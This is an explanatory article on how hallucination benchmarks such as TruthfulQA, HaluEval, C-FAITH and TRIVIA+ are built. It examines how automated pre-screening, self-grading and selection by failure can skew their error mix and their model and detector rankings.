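# Self-Grading and Automated Pre-Screening in the Construction of Hallucination Benchmarks

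## How model answers are turned into a set of verified hallucinations

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a large language model produces. The term also applies when a model answers from a supplied text and adds something the text does not support. A hallucination benchmark is a collection of questions and model answers, with each answer labeled as a hallucination or as sound. Developers use these benchmarks to measure how often models hallucinate, and researchers also use them to test detectors, which predict whether an answer contains a hallucination.

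Definitions of hallucination differ. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts a statement as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the model's training data or its input, so a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) leaves the decision to a human expert and includes incoherent and unverified statements. Many benchmark builders use the broader definition, which covers statements that are false or unsupported by a given source. The arithmetic of screening is the same under any of these definitions.

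Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, describe two usual ways to collect hallucinations. Researchers either instruct a model to write a plausible but false answer, or put questions to a model and pick out the bad answers. The second method yields errors that the model makes without being told to, but they are scattered among sound answers, and people take a long time to check them all carefully. A model can label answers quickly and cheaply. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled 300,000 answers in about an hour for roughly $176. A common compromise is therefore to run an automated check on every answer and have people read only some of them.

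### From question to released set

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) document each step in turning model answers into verified hallucinations for TRIVIA+, a benchmark they built largely at Amazon. In TRIVIA+, a hallucination is a claim that the accompanying passage contradicts or does not mention.

The process starts with a set of questions. Chen and colleagues took theirs from five existing datasets, each with a passage to answer from and a reference answer, which the builders treat as correct. The choice of dataset affects how many hallucinations turn up later. Annotators found them in 14.4% of the answers to questions about COVID-19 and in 50.0% of the answers to questions from DROP, a dataset that calls for reasoning over paragraphs. Norman and colleagues want domain experts involved from this stage on, and argue that a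 benchmark lacks validity without them. Reference answers can also be wrong, and a screen that compares model answers with wrong references will flag some correct answers. In HalluLens, a model writes both the questions and the reference answers from Wikipedia pages, and Bang and colleagues found 2.8% of the reference answers incorrect in the subset they checked.

The next component is the generator, the model whose answers the project collects. TRIVIA+ uses three generators: a commercial model with more than 150 billion parameters, which the team could not name for legal reasons, and two smaller models, Gemma-7b and Mixtral 8x7b.

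An automated pre-screen then selects which answers go on to human review or stay in the benchmark. TRIVIA+ used ROUGE, a simple measure of word overlap, to compare the commercial model's answers with the reference answers. It kept the questions that scored below 0.1, on the hypothesis that an answer sharing few words with the reference is more often wrong. The two smaller models then answered the same questions. Other projects use a judge, a model that classifies whether an answer contains a hallucination. In *Med-HEAL* (2026), a small medical example, BioMistral-7B answered questions about hospital discharge summaries, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and returned "match" or "mismatch", and medical students checked 100 samples. *Med-HEAL* did not use self-grading, in which one model is both generator and judge.

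A screen often flags more answers than people have time to read, so the builders draw a sample. A random sample preserves the mix of errors among the flagged answers, apart from chance variation. Selecting the answers on which the judge was most confident changes that mix, and confidence is also a poor guide to correctness. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found that OpenAI's gpt-6-sol made 69% of its wrong decisions with a stated confidence of 90% or more.

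Finally, qualified people read the remaining answers, and those in which they confirm an error become verified hallucinations. They need to know whether to check each answer against the reference answer alone or against the facts in general, because the two criteria can give opposite labels. For TRIVIA+, 18 people fluent in English labelled the answers sentence by sentence, and an answer counted as a hallucination if any sentence was labelled as hallucinated. In the first round, two people labelled each item, and up to four more joined when they disagreed. In the second, after the team had dropped the weakest annotators, three people labelled each item. Human labels of this kind still contain mistakes. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed with each other were right 89% of the time. The released set holds 3,224 answers, 1,123 of them hallucinations.

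### What expert review repairs

An invented example shows how each step filters the errors. Suppose a generator answers 10,000 questions, and 2,000 of the answers contain one hallucination each. Of these, 800 give a wrong number, 800 give a wrong name, and 400 repeat a common misconception. The pre-screen flags 90% of the wrong numbers, 60% of the wrong names and 20% of the misconceptions. It also flags 320 answers that contain no hallucination.

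| Answers (invented example) | All | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| Wrong name | 800 | 480 | 320 |
| Common misconception | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| All hallucinations | 2,000 | 1,280 | 720 |
| Sound answers | 8,000 | 320 | 7,680 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,600 | 8,400 |

Four measures describe this table. Prevalence is the share of all collected answers that contain a hallucination, here 2,000 of 10,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of all real hallucinations that the pre-screen flags, 1,280 of 2,000, or 64%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are real hallucinations, 1,280 of 1,600, or 80%. The error distribution is the way hallucinations divide among types, which in this pile is 40% numbers, 40% names and 20% misconceptions. (Subjects or levels of difficulty can take the place of types.)

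The experts then read the 1,600 flagged answers. If they make no mistakes, they remove the 320 false positives (sound answers that the screen labelled as hallucinations), and every remaining answer contains an error. Nobody reads the 8,400 unflagged answers, about one in twelve of which are false negatives (720 hallucinations that the screen labelled as sound). A second reviewer or a stricter protocol would not find these as long as reviewers see only what the screen has flagged.

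*MAM-AI* (2026), which tested a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, acknowledges this limit. A judge flagged answers that could endanger a patient, a narrower category than hallucination. A second model re-examined only the flagged answers and rejected about 4 of 31 flags. *MAM-AI* notes that the resulting counts therefore bound the flagged errors, not necessarily all errors. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the second model's verdicts.

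Automated screens produce many false positives. In TRIVIA+, annotators confirmed a hallucination in only 18.4% of the commercial model's 1,006 answers, although the word-overlap filter had selected them as suspicious. Sometimes the false positives are good expert prose. Norman and colleagues applied several automatic hallucination scores to answers to medical questions by a physician and by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The physician scored considerably worse, mainly because his answers scored higher for the density of factual claims. An expert reader would quickly recognize that the physician's answers were sound, but would never see a fluent, well-referenced wrong answer that those scores had let through.

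Recall therefore matters more than precision when people check the flagged answers afterwards, because an expert can discard a false positive in minutes but a missed hallucination never reaches the benchmark. Judges with the same overall score can differ widely in recall. Liu and colleagues ran six judges over 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers written from source texts. Annotators had found unsupported or contradictory content in 943 of the answers. Two of the judges, gpt-6-sol and pplx-decider (a Perplexity model that returns only a verdict and its probability), tied at about 82.7% on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hallucinated and sound answers that a judge labels correctly. pplx-decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

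At these rates, pplx-decider would pass about 700 answers to experts, of which 646 are real hallucinations, and gpt-6-sol would pass about 1,390, of which 887 are real. Screening with pplx-decider would waste very little of the experts' time, but they would finish with about 240 fewer hallucinations than with gpt-6-sol, and no one could tell from the finished set that any were missing.

### How screening changes the mix of errors

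If a screen missed errors at random, the set would merely be smaller. The trouble comes when recall differs between types. Let pₖ be the true share of type k among all hallucinations and rₖ the screen's recall for that type. Out of N hallucinations, N × pₖ belong to type k, and the screen flags N × pₖ × rₖ of them. Expert review removes only sound answers, so this number stands. Dividing it by the total number of flagged hallucinations cancels N and leaves the share of type k after screening:

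sₖ = pₖrₖ / (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ)

The denominator is the screen's overall recall. A type therefore gains share if the screen catches it more often than the average hallucination, and loses share if less often. Precision does not appear in the formula, so a builder can report excellent precision and still release a badly skewed set.

For the invented pile, the three products are 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for numbers, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for names and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for misconceptions, which add up to 0.64. Numbers now make up 56% of the set, names 37.5% and misconceptions about 6%, down from 20%. All 1,280 labels are correct, but the set is unrepresentative because of which answers got in. Checking the labels again would not reveal this, because each label concerns only one answer.

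The formula assumes that experts confirm every real hallucination they see and that sampling among flagged answers is random. If either assumption fails, rₖ has to be multiplied by a further factor for each type in both places it appears. For example, if experts overlook half of the flagged misconceptions, the product for that type is halved.

Liu and colleagues found uneven recall in a test on ContraDoc, a collection of news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories into which its makers had inserted self-contradictions. These contradictions are the hallucinations to be detected. gpt-6-sol caught 90% of the 63 contradictions that involved a negation or a number, 71% of the 306 about content and 40% of the 58 about a character's perspective or emotion. By the formula, using this judge as a pre-screen would reduce the perspective and emotion cases from 13.6% of the set to 7.8% and raise the negation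 and number cases from 14.8% to 19.1%. The shift is smaller than in the invented example but in the same direction.

Pre-screening can skew a set by more than topic. On RAGTruth, pplx-decider caught 57% of the answers with one marked error and 96% of those with three or more. It caught 71% of the answers with an evident error, but only 42% of those whose errors were all subtle. A set screened with it would therefore lean towards answers with obvious errors, and often several of them.

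The types of hallucination that judges miss most also vary. Wrong numbers are easy to catch in the example, but in *FRED* (2025), which includes financial question answering, Phi-4 models missed a notable proportion of numerical errors, though they were mostly right when they reported one. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) gives some indirect support for the example's low figure for misconceptions. It found that a model's recall for false statements rose with the number of facts it could supply correctly, which suggests that a judge would do badly on a subject that it has wrong itself. Recall can also be fairly even across types. On TRIVIA+, a judge based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 caught 83.2% of the claims that contradicted the passage and 74.1% of those that the passage did not mention, a difference that Chen and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

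Some builders select in the other direction. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinated computer code, runs four judges on each sample and favours the hallucinations that they accept, because its makers want errors that strong models fail to notice. In the invented pile, keeping only the hallucinations that the screen had passed would yield 80 wrong numbers, 320 wrong names and 320 misconceptions, making misconceptions 44% of the set. Such a set is useful as a collection of hard cases, but it is no more representative than a set selected the other way.

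### Four uses of the finished set

Whether this matters depends on how people use the benchmark. The four common uses are estimating prevalence, describing the types of error, testing detectors and ranking models.

A screen that misses hallucinations makes them seem less prevalent than they are, even if it misses all types equally. Dividing the 1,280 verified hallucinations by the 10,000 answers gives 12.8%, when the true rate is 20%. That figure is only a lower bound unless people also check a random sample of the unflagged answers and use it to correct the estimate. The share of hallucinations in a released set is an even worse estimate, because the builders have often raised it on purpose. Chen and colleagues say they used their filter to enrich TRIVIA+ with hallucinations, so its 35% does not measure how often the three generators hallucinate on the original questions. Ren and colleagues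 chose 800 query-response pairs from real conversations without screening for hallucinations, so the 251 they found (31.4%) can serve as an estimate for the kind of conversation they sampled.

Unequal recall makes a benchmark unusable for describing error types, and the formula directly measures the distortion. A reader of the hypothetical benchmark would conclude that misconceptions are a minor problem, accounting for one in sixteen hallucinations, when they account for one in five.

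The effect on testing detectors is less obvious. Suppose the success of two detectors depends only on the type of error. Detector A has the same catch rates as the pre-screen, which are 90% for wrong numbers, 60% for wrong names and 20% for misconceptions. Detector B catches 60%, 60% and 80%. On the full pile of 2,000 hallucinations, each catches 1,280, a recall of 64%. On the released set of 1,280, A catches 952, or 74%, and B catches 784, or 61%. The benchmark therefore scores A 13 points higher than an equally good detector because A resembles the pre-screen. If the pre-screen itself were entered as a detector and repeated its verdicts, it would score 100%, because the released set contains only hallucinations it caught.

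A detector test also needs answers without hallucinations. If the builders use unflagged answers without checking them, about 8.6% will be hallucinations labeled as sound, and a detector will lose points for catching them. Labels assigned by a model can also distort a detector's score. Chen and colleagues tested a detector that was a judge model with three worked examples in its prompt. They scored it against labels that a model had assigned using the same prompt without the examples, and then against human labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.929 on the model's labels and 0.692 on the human ones. Expert review fixes this part of the problem.

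Chen and colleagues concede that their word-overlap filter may have left out subtle hallucinations, which keep most of the wording of the reference answer. They point out that detectors performed almost equally well on answers with an overlap below 0.01 and on answers between 0.01 and 0.1. This is less reassuring than it looks, because both groups had passed the filter. The comparison leaves out answers with an overlap above 0.1, where the subtle errors would be.

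Ranking models by how few errors they make on the benchmark's questions is the most robust of the four uses. *Benchmark^2* (2026) cut general-purpose benchmarks down to the items that best separated strong models from weak ones. The ranking from 35% of the items agreed closely with the ranking from the full benchmark (0.93 on a scale where 1 means full agreement), and agreement was 0.88 with 10% of the items. But those items were chosen to preserve the ranking, which is not how a hallucination screen selects items.

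A skewed set can reverse the ranking of models that get different kinds of questions wrong. Suppose two further models answer the questions behind the 2,000 hallucinations. Model X errs on 50% of the number and name questions and 10% of the misconception questions, while model Y errs on 40% and 90%. Over all 2,000 questions, X errs on 42% and Y on 50%, so X ranks higher. On the 1,280 questions that remain after the screen, X errs on 47.5% and Y on 43%, so Y ranks higher.

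The screen may also be more accurate on some generators' answers than on others'. On RAGTruth, Liu and colleagues found that pplx-decider had a balanced accuracy of 85% on answers from Llama-2 models but 54% on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where chance is 50%. For gpt-6-sol, the corresponding figures were 78% and 80%. A builder who used pplx-decider to screen answers from several generators could not safely compare the generators by counting how many of each one's errors ended up in the set.

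## HaluEval: one model writes the wrong answers, selects them and is tested on them

The screens described so far sort a model's ordinary answers. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) instead had ChatGPT write false answers, choose which to keep, and then take a test on them. They define a hallucination as any content that conflicts with the source or cannot be verified against available knowledge.

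HaluEval has 35,000 samples in two parts. The larger part has 30,000 samples, with hallucinations that ChatGPT wrote when prompted to. The smaller part has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT answers to queries that an automated screen had picked, and people labelled these answers. The scores are out of date because the study used gpt-3.5-turbo as ChatGPT, but researchers still test detectors on the data.

### Errors written on request

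The 30,000 samples are split equally among question answering, dialogue and summarization. For question answering, the team took 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several reasoning steps. They gave ChatGPT each question with its right answer and a passage of background knowledge, and asked for a wrong answer that sounds plausible. The prompt described four kinds of error: contradicting the passage, misreading the question, answering at the wrong level of detail, and drawing an inference that the passage does not support. Its first worked example is a question about which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the false one is U.S. Highway 70.

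ChatGPT wrote two candidate false answers for each question. The team gave it the whole instruction in one message for the first answer, and piece by piece over a conversation for the second.

With this method, benchmark builders don't have to search through correct answers for rare errors. Each false answer comes with a true one to the same question, and builders can generate more false answers of any type. But ChatGPT is given the correct answer when it writes the false one, so each item contains ChatGPT's version of a plausible mistake, which it might never make if it were just asked the question.

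The prompt also shapes the error distribution. In dialogue, 8,330 of the 10,000 false responses belong to the pattern that swaps the right person or thing for a very similar one. In question answering, 5,102 of the 10,000 false answers belong to the pattern "too general or too specific". These shares reflect how ChatGPT worked through a menu of error types, so they are not evidence of how often it makes such errors in normal use. Li and colleagues suggest that researchers use both parts of the benchmark to study what kinds of content models tend to hallucinate, but the written part cannot support that use.

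Some of the requested errors need not be false. For example, "a federal highway in Kentucky" is an unhelpful answer to the Zilpo Road question, but it is not untrue. One of the summarization patterns requires a summary that is factual but contains information the article does not support. A detector that looks only for false claims will lose points on both kinds of item, even when it correctly finds none.

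### A choice with no option to reject

ChatGPT then acted as judge of the two candidates. The prompt asked it to select the "best and correct" answer. It had to choose one, and if both were wrong, it was to choose the better one. In Li and colleagues' worked example, one answer was right and the other was false, and the right one was the correct choice. In the actual task, both answers were supposed to be false, and Li and colleagues expected ChatGPT to choose the one closest to the right answer.

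This means the step compares two candidates without checking whether the chosen one is fit for the benchmark. If both are clumsy, the less clumsy one goes in. If one happens to be correct, perhaps because ChatGPT has written another name for the right answer, the prompt favours that one. Suppose that each attempt at a false answer has a 5% chance of being correct, independently of the other, and that ChatGPT always prefers a correct answer when it sees one. Then 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the answers labelled as hallucinations would be correct, so the selection step, which is meant to improve quality, would nearly double the labelling errors.

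The 5% is invented, and the HaluEval paper has no measured figure to replace it, because Li and colleagues report no human check of the 30,000 samples. Their appendices contain the prompts and the number of samples for each error pattern, and they concede in the limitations section that the generated samples still need quality control.

The order of the candidates may also matter. In the printed prompts, the candidate from the single-message instruction always comes first, and in the worked examples shown, the first answer is the right choice. If ChatGPT favoured the first position, its selections would have depended partly on which instruction produced each answer, regardless of plausibility. Li and colleagues do not report swapping the order.

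### Testing ChatGPT on its own selection

In the test, a model sees one answer at a time, chosen at random from the right answer and the false one. It has to say whether the answer contains a hallucination, so guessing is right about 50% of the time.

| Accuracy (%) | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62.6 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Claude 2 | 69.8 | 64.7 | 57.8 |
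| Claude | 67.6 | 64.8 | 53.8 |
| GPT-3 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

A good part of ChatGPT's low score on question answering, 62.59%, reflects missing knowledge rather than a failure to recognise its own errors. ChatGPT had the background passage when it wrote and selected the wrong answers, but the standard question-answering test leaves the passage out. One item asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party", so a model that does not know who opened the building can only guess. When Li and colleagues supplied relevant facts from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's accuracy rose to 76.83%.

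The selection step should still have made the test harder for ChatGPT than for other models. Suppose ChatGPT would accept 30% of its false answers if it judged them individually. If it always selects an answer it would accept when at least one of the two candidates qualifies, it will accept 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the selected answers. A second model of equal ability, whose errors are unrelated to ChatGPT's, would still accept only 30%, so the benchmark would rank ChatGPT lower only because ChatGPT had selected the answers.

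The results neither confirm nor rule out such an effect. Both Claude models beat ChatGPT on question answering, as we would expect if the effect were present, but ChatGPT beat both on dialogue and summarization. The models also differ in general ability, and these scores cannot separate the two influences. Testing every model on the candidates that ChatGPT had rejected would have helped, but Li and colleagues report no such test. The scores also do not measure self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output, which requires experiments of a different design.

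The published counts do not allow a breakdown by error type either. Li and colleagues list 3,106 summaries of the "factual but unsupported" type that ChatGPT failed to recognise, but only 2,614 samples of that type in total. One of the two figures must be wrong or count something else, so the recall formula from the previous section cannot be applied reliably here.

### A self-check that can throw items out

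Letting a model discard its own work can improve the labels considerably. In *C-FAITH*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese benchmark of 60,702 items from 1,399 documents, using one model, Qwen-2-72B-Instruct, for most of the work. The model read a document and wrote a question and its correct answer. It then wrote false responses and assigned each a type, such as a wrong entity or a wrong time or place. The same model then checked each of these pieces against written rules, and the pipeline dropped any that failed or received an uncertain verdict.

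To test this check, Zhang and colleagues drew random samples of 300 correct answers, 300 false responses and 300 type labels from the unchecked data, and the same numbers from the checked data. Three Chinese college students rated each item, and the majority vote decided the rating.

| Share that people rated as right (%) | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 96.33 | 98.67 |
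| False responses | 92.00 | 99.00 |
| Type labels | 76.00 | 94.33 |

Among the false responses, the number of bad ones fell from 24 in 300 to 3 in 300, far more than chance would produce. The type labels improved even more. Among the correct answers, the number of bad ones fell from 11 to 4, which chance could explain.

So self-grading does not always ruin a dataset. One likely reason is that the checker had an easy task, since it could compare the text with the extracted facts and a list of rules instead of relying on memory. HaluEval's results also suggest this, because ChatGPT did much better once it had the relevant facts. But Zhang and colleagues did not try a different model as checker, so we cannot tell from their figures whether one would have done better or worse than Qwen.

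The figures also cover only the items that passed, so they do not show how many good items the check discarded. Suppose 920 of 1,000 false responses are good. One check might pass 920 responses, 911 of them good, while a stricter one might pass 700, 693 of them good. People would rate about 99% of either set as good, but the first check discards 9 good items and the second discards 227. If those 227 were mostly the subtle ones, the stricter check would leave a benchmark with accurate labels but few errors that are hard to detect. Telling these cases apart would require human ratings of the rejected items, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

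Zhang and colleagues also used the checker to tune the prompts for writing the data. It reported what was wrong with failed items, another agent rewrote the prompts, and the version with the highest pass rate was kept. After two rounds, the share of items that passed all three checks had risen from 62.50% to 88.41%. The checker decided which items passed, so the increase shows that the generator got better at producing items the checker would pass. People rated the data with and without the check, but not before and after the tuning.

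It is unclear how this changed the mix of errors. The revised definition of a time-and-place error included a new example answer with an obviously wrong date, which might favour crude errors. But under the revised rules for false responses, the model had to include some true details to make the responses more convincing. Better labels are useful either way, but they do not show that the benchmark covers the errors models make unprompted.

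### Length, wording and the answer in the prompt

The form of a false answer written on request can also reveal that it is false. HaluEval's prompt allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the right one, which is a large difference when the right answer is a single word such as "Conservative". Similarly, in the test prompt for question answering, the first example of a correct answer has three words and the first example of a hallucinated one has 22.

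*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones and vary more in length, including in HaluEval. Simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. The paper suggests that wordiness and hallucination may be fundamentally linked. That may be true of answers that models give freely, but HaluEval is weak evidence for it because its makers told the generator it could add words. A detector that flags long answers will do well on such data without checking facts.

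In the preprint *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for a more serious giveaway. They ran 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a smaller selection with eleven other open models. Many of the methods search a model's internal activations, as it processes or produces an answer, for patterns that accompany errors. They scored the methods by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen sound one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

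According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, four of the six datasets put both the true and the false answer in the prompt: HaluEval, the medical dataset MedHallu, a set of legal questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, a model answers freely and its answers are labeled afterwards.

As a control, they used a simple measure of word similarity between the false answer and the true one, which uses no model activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Their own detector, DRIFT, which tracks how activations change from layer to layer, scored 0.96 on HaluEval. When they reran DRIFT on HaluEval with answers that the model generated freely, the score fell to 0.62.

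Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute most of this large drop to removing the true answer from the prompt, but two other things also changed. The errors were now the model's own instead of ones ChatGPT had invented, and the new answers needed new labels. The experiment therefore shows that a high score on HaluEval does not carry over to free answers, but not how much of the drop comes from each change.

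The fault that Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe may lie in how detector studies format the data, because HaluEval's own standard test shows one answer at a time. HaluEval also has a variant that adds the right answer for comparison, but ChatGPT scored 49.19% on question answering there, so it did not exploit the giveaway. The word-similarity control needs the true answer, so it could not serve as a detector in practice. Some of the preprint's figures also conflict. DRIFT's score on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in the table of follow-up checks. The text puts every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the main results include scores of 0.78 and 0.39.

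The comparison between detectors is more informative than the average inflation. SAPLMA, an older detector that also reads activations, scored 0.54 on HaluEval, far behind DRIFT's 0.96. On HaluBench, where the answers were freely written, the two tied at 0.91. Someone who chose a detector by its HaluEval score would have dismissed SAPLMA, one of the two best performers on HaluBench. How a benchmark obtains its errors can thus change the ranking of detectors, as in the previous section's invented example.

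### Keeping the queries on which ChatGPT disagreed with itself

The smaller part of HaluEval avoids most of these problems because it uses ordinary ChatGPT answers labelled by people, but it has a screening problem. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT answer each of the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a dataset for training assistants, three times. They compared the three answers using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and kept the 5,000 queries with the lowest average similarity, just under a tenth of the total.

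The screen at this stage relied on an idea from SelfCheckGPT, a detector published earlier in 2023, which is that a model making something up will probably make up something different each time. No judge assessed whether anything was true. The method is attractive because it needs no reference answers or second model.

The human labelling was careful. Li and colleagues chose thirty labellers with at least an undergraduate education, all of whom had agreed well with the researchers on trial examples. Three of them labelled each answer with the help of a search engine, and the majority label was used. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.811, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. The labellers found hallucinations in 977 of the 5,000 answers, or 19.5%.

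Li and colleagues present the 19.5% as evidence of how often ChatGPT hallucinates, but it is the rate among only the tenth of queries that drew the least consistent answers. Nobody labelled the other 47,000. The rate over all queries would be about 3.7% if 2% of those drew hallucinated answers, and about 10.9% if 10% did. The labels establish only that at least 977 of the 52,000 queries, or 1.9%, drew a hallucinated answer.

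If the screen worked as intended, the true rate is below 19.5%. But answers can also differ for reasons other than hallucination. Three short stories written to the same prompt will have little in common, and "story" is among the most frequent topics in the answers given to the labellers. Four in five of the selected answers contained no hallucination. Without a labelled sample of the discarded queries, we cannot tell whether the screen raised the share of hallucinations, or by how much.

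This uneven balance also affects the test scores on the smaller part. A rule that calls every answer sound would be right 80.5% of the time. ChatGPT, judging answers that ChatGPT had written, scored 79.44%, slightly worse than the rule. (A second table in the same paper gives 86.22%, with no explanation for the difference.) Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon scored between 19% and 20.5%, about what they would get by calling every answer a hallucination. Accuracy is not very informative on a set this uneven, and separate figures for recall and precision would have been more useful.

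### What three matching answers conceal

A consistency screen predictably misses the errors that a model makes every time. If a model gives a particular wrong answer to a question with probability q, and the samples are independent, then three samples all give that answer with probability q³. This is 86% at q = 0.95 and 6% at q = 0.4, so a screen that discards a question when all three answers match will lose most of the errors that the model makes consistently and few of those it makes less often.

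HaluEval's screen was probably stricter than that. It kept only the 10% of queries whose answers were least similar, so two matching answers out of three may have been enough to exclude a query. The table shows both versions, and the results for ten samples, assuming that the model's other answers to the question all differ from one another.

| Probability q of the same wrong answer | All three match | At least two of three match | All ten match |
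|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 99.97% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 99% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 78% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 6% | 35% | 0.01% |

Drawing more samples helps with moderately stable errors, but even ten samples would usually miss an error with q = 0.99.

The effect on the error distribution follows from the formula in the previous section. Suppose half of a model's hallucinations are stable (q = 0.95) and half are unstable (q = 0.4). If the screen discards a question only when all three answers match, its recall is about 14% for the stable errors and 94% for the unstable ones. The stable errors then fall from 50% of the hallucinations to 13% of those that remain. If the screen discards a question when any two answers match, they fall to about 1%.

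How much this matters depends on how common stable errors are. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) partly answer this for short factual questions, counting any answer that differs from the reference as a hallucination. They asked each model every question six times and counted it as knowing the answer if all six attempts were correct. They then asked the same questions under different instructions, some of them ordinary requests for a clear and accurate reply. The models got roughly 4% to 14% of these known answers wrong, depending on the model, the dataset and the instructions.

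Simhi and colleagues next measured how certain the models were of these errors, using three methods. The first was the probability of the answer's first word or word fragment, and the second was the gap between that probability and that of the next most likely candidate. The third, semantic entropy, samples several answers and groups them by meaning, much like HaluEval's screen. They set the threshold for high certainty at the point that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Across models, datasets and methods, the models made between 9% and 43% of the errors with high certainty. Measured by semantic entropy, the share was 11% on one dataset and 20% on the other for Mistral-7B, and 23% and 31% for its instruction-tuned version.

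These percentages are shares of only the errors that a model made despite being able to answer correctly. They exclude hallucinations that occurred because the model did not know the answer or had learned a wrong one. Firmly learned misconceptions might well be even more stable, but *HACK* does not measure that.

About 20% of the instruction-tuned Mistral's errors had a first-word probability of 0.9 or more. If that probability approximates the chance of repeating the whole answer, which is reasonable for answers of a few words, three repeated samples would match at least 73% of the time for these errors. Rewording the question does not reliably expose them either. Simhi and colleagues found that high-certainty errors recurred across differently worded prompts more often than other errors did. On one dataset, the overlap between two sets of prompts was 41% for Mistral's high-certainty errors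 and 14% for random groups of its errors of the same size. Methods that withhold an answer when the model seems uncertain did well on hallucinations in general and much worse on high-certainty ones.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a more extreme case. One of their detectors measures how much a model's activations vary over ten sampled answers and treats high variation as a sign of error. It scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, well below chance, which they attribute to models confidently repeating popular myths. On questions like these, a screen that kept the most variable answers would tend to keep correct ones. The same detector scored 0.82 on HaluBench, so variation can be a useful signal where errors come from gaps in knowledge.

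The models in *HACK* are small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, but larger models may not make fewer stable errors. Simhi and colleagues saw no improvement between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors that a model repeats over many samples and found that their frequency stays level or rises as models grow. All four types of detector it tested had clear difficulty with these errors. Its proposed remedy, a probe that also uses a second model, improved detection. Comparing answers with a trusted reference would also catch repeated errors, because the comparison doesn't depend on how often the model gives the same answer.

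## TruthfulQA and SimpleQA: keeping the questions that a model got wrong

HaluEval kept the queries on which ChatGPT's answers varied most, without checking whether any of the answers were true. A builder who already has reference answers can use a more direct method, selection by failure, which means putting each question to a model and keeping the ones it gets wrong. The builder discards the model's wrong answers, and every model tested later, including the one used for selection, answers the questions afresh.

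### TruthfulQA's filtered and unfiltered questions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures how often models repeat popular falsehoods, using 817 questions in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. The benchmark counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. A hallucination here is therefore a false statement about the world.

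For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely. They tested these on the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, using a fixed prompt that contained a few trivia questions with their answers. They randomly sampled several answers to each question and dropped the questions that the model consistently got right, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned about the model's weaknesses to write 380 "unfiltered" questions, which they did not test on it. They do not report how many questions the filter dropped.

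Human evaluators gave each answer a truth score between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues publish each model's average score on all the questions and on the unfiltered ones, so readers can work out the average on the filtered ones by subtraction.

| Average truth score | Filtered | Unfiltered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, prompt used for selection | 0.144 | 0.284 | 0.140 |
| GPT-3 175B, prompt urging care | 0.578 | 0.595 | 0.017 |
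| GPT-3 6.7B | 0.217 | 0.258 | 0.041 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.238 | 0.287 | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.289 | 0.298 | 0.009 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 0.396 | 0.375 | −0.021 |

Most of these models do somewhat worse on the filtered questions, but the selecting model loses 14 points, while GPT-J and the smaller GPT-3 lose four or five. About nine points of its loss therefore seem to come from its having been used to select the questions. Much of that effect also seems to depend on the prompt, since the same 175-billion-parameter model loses between 1.7 and 7.5 points with the five other prompts that Lin and colleagues tried.

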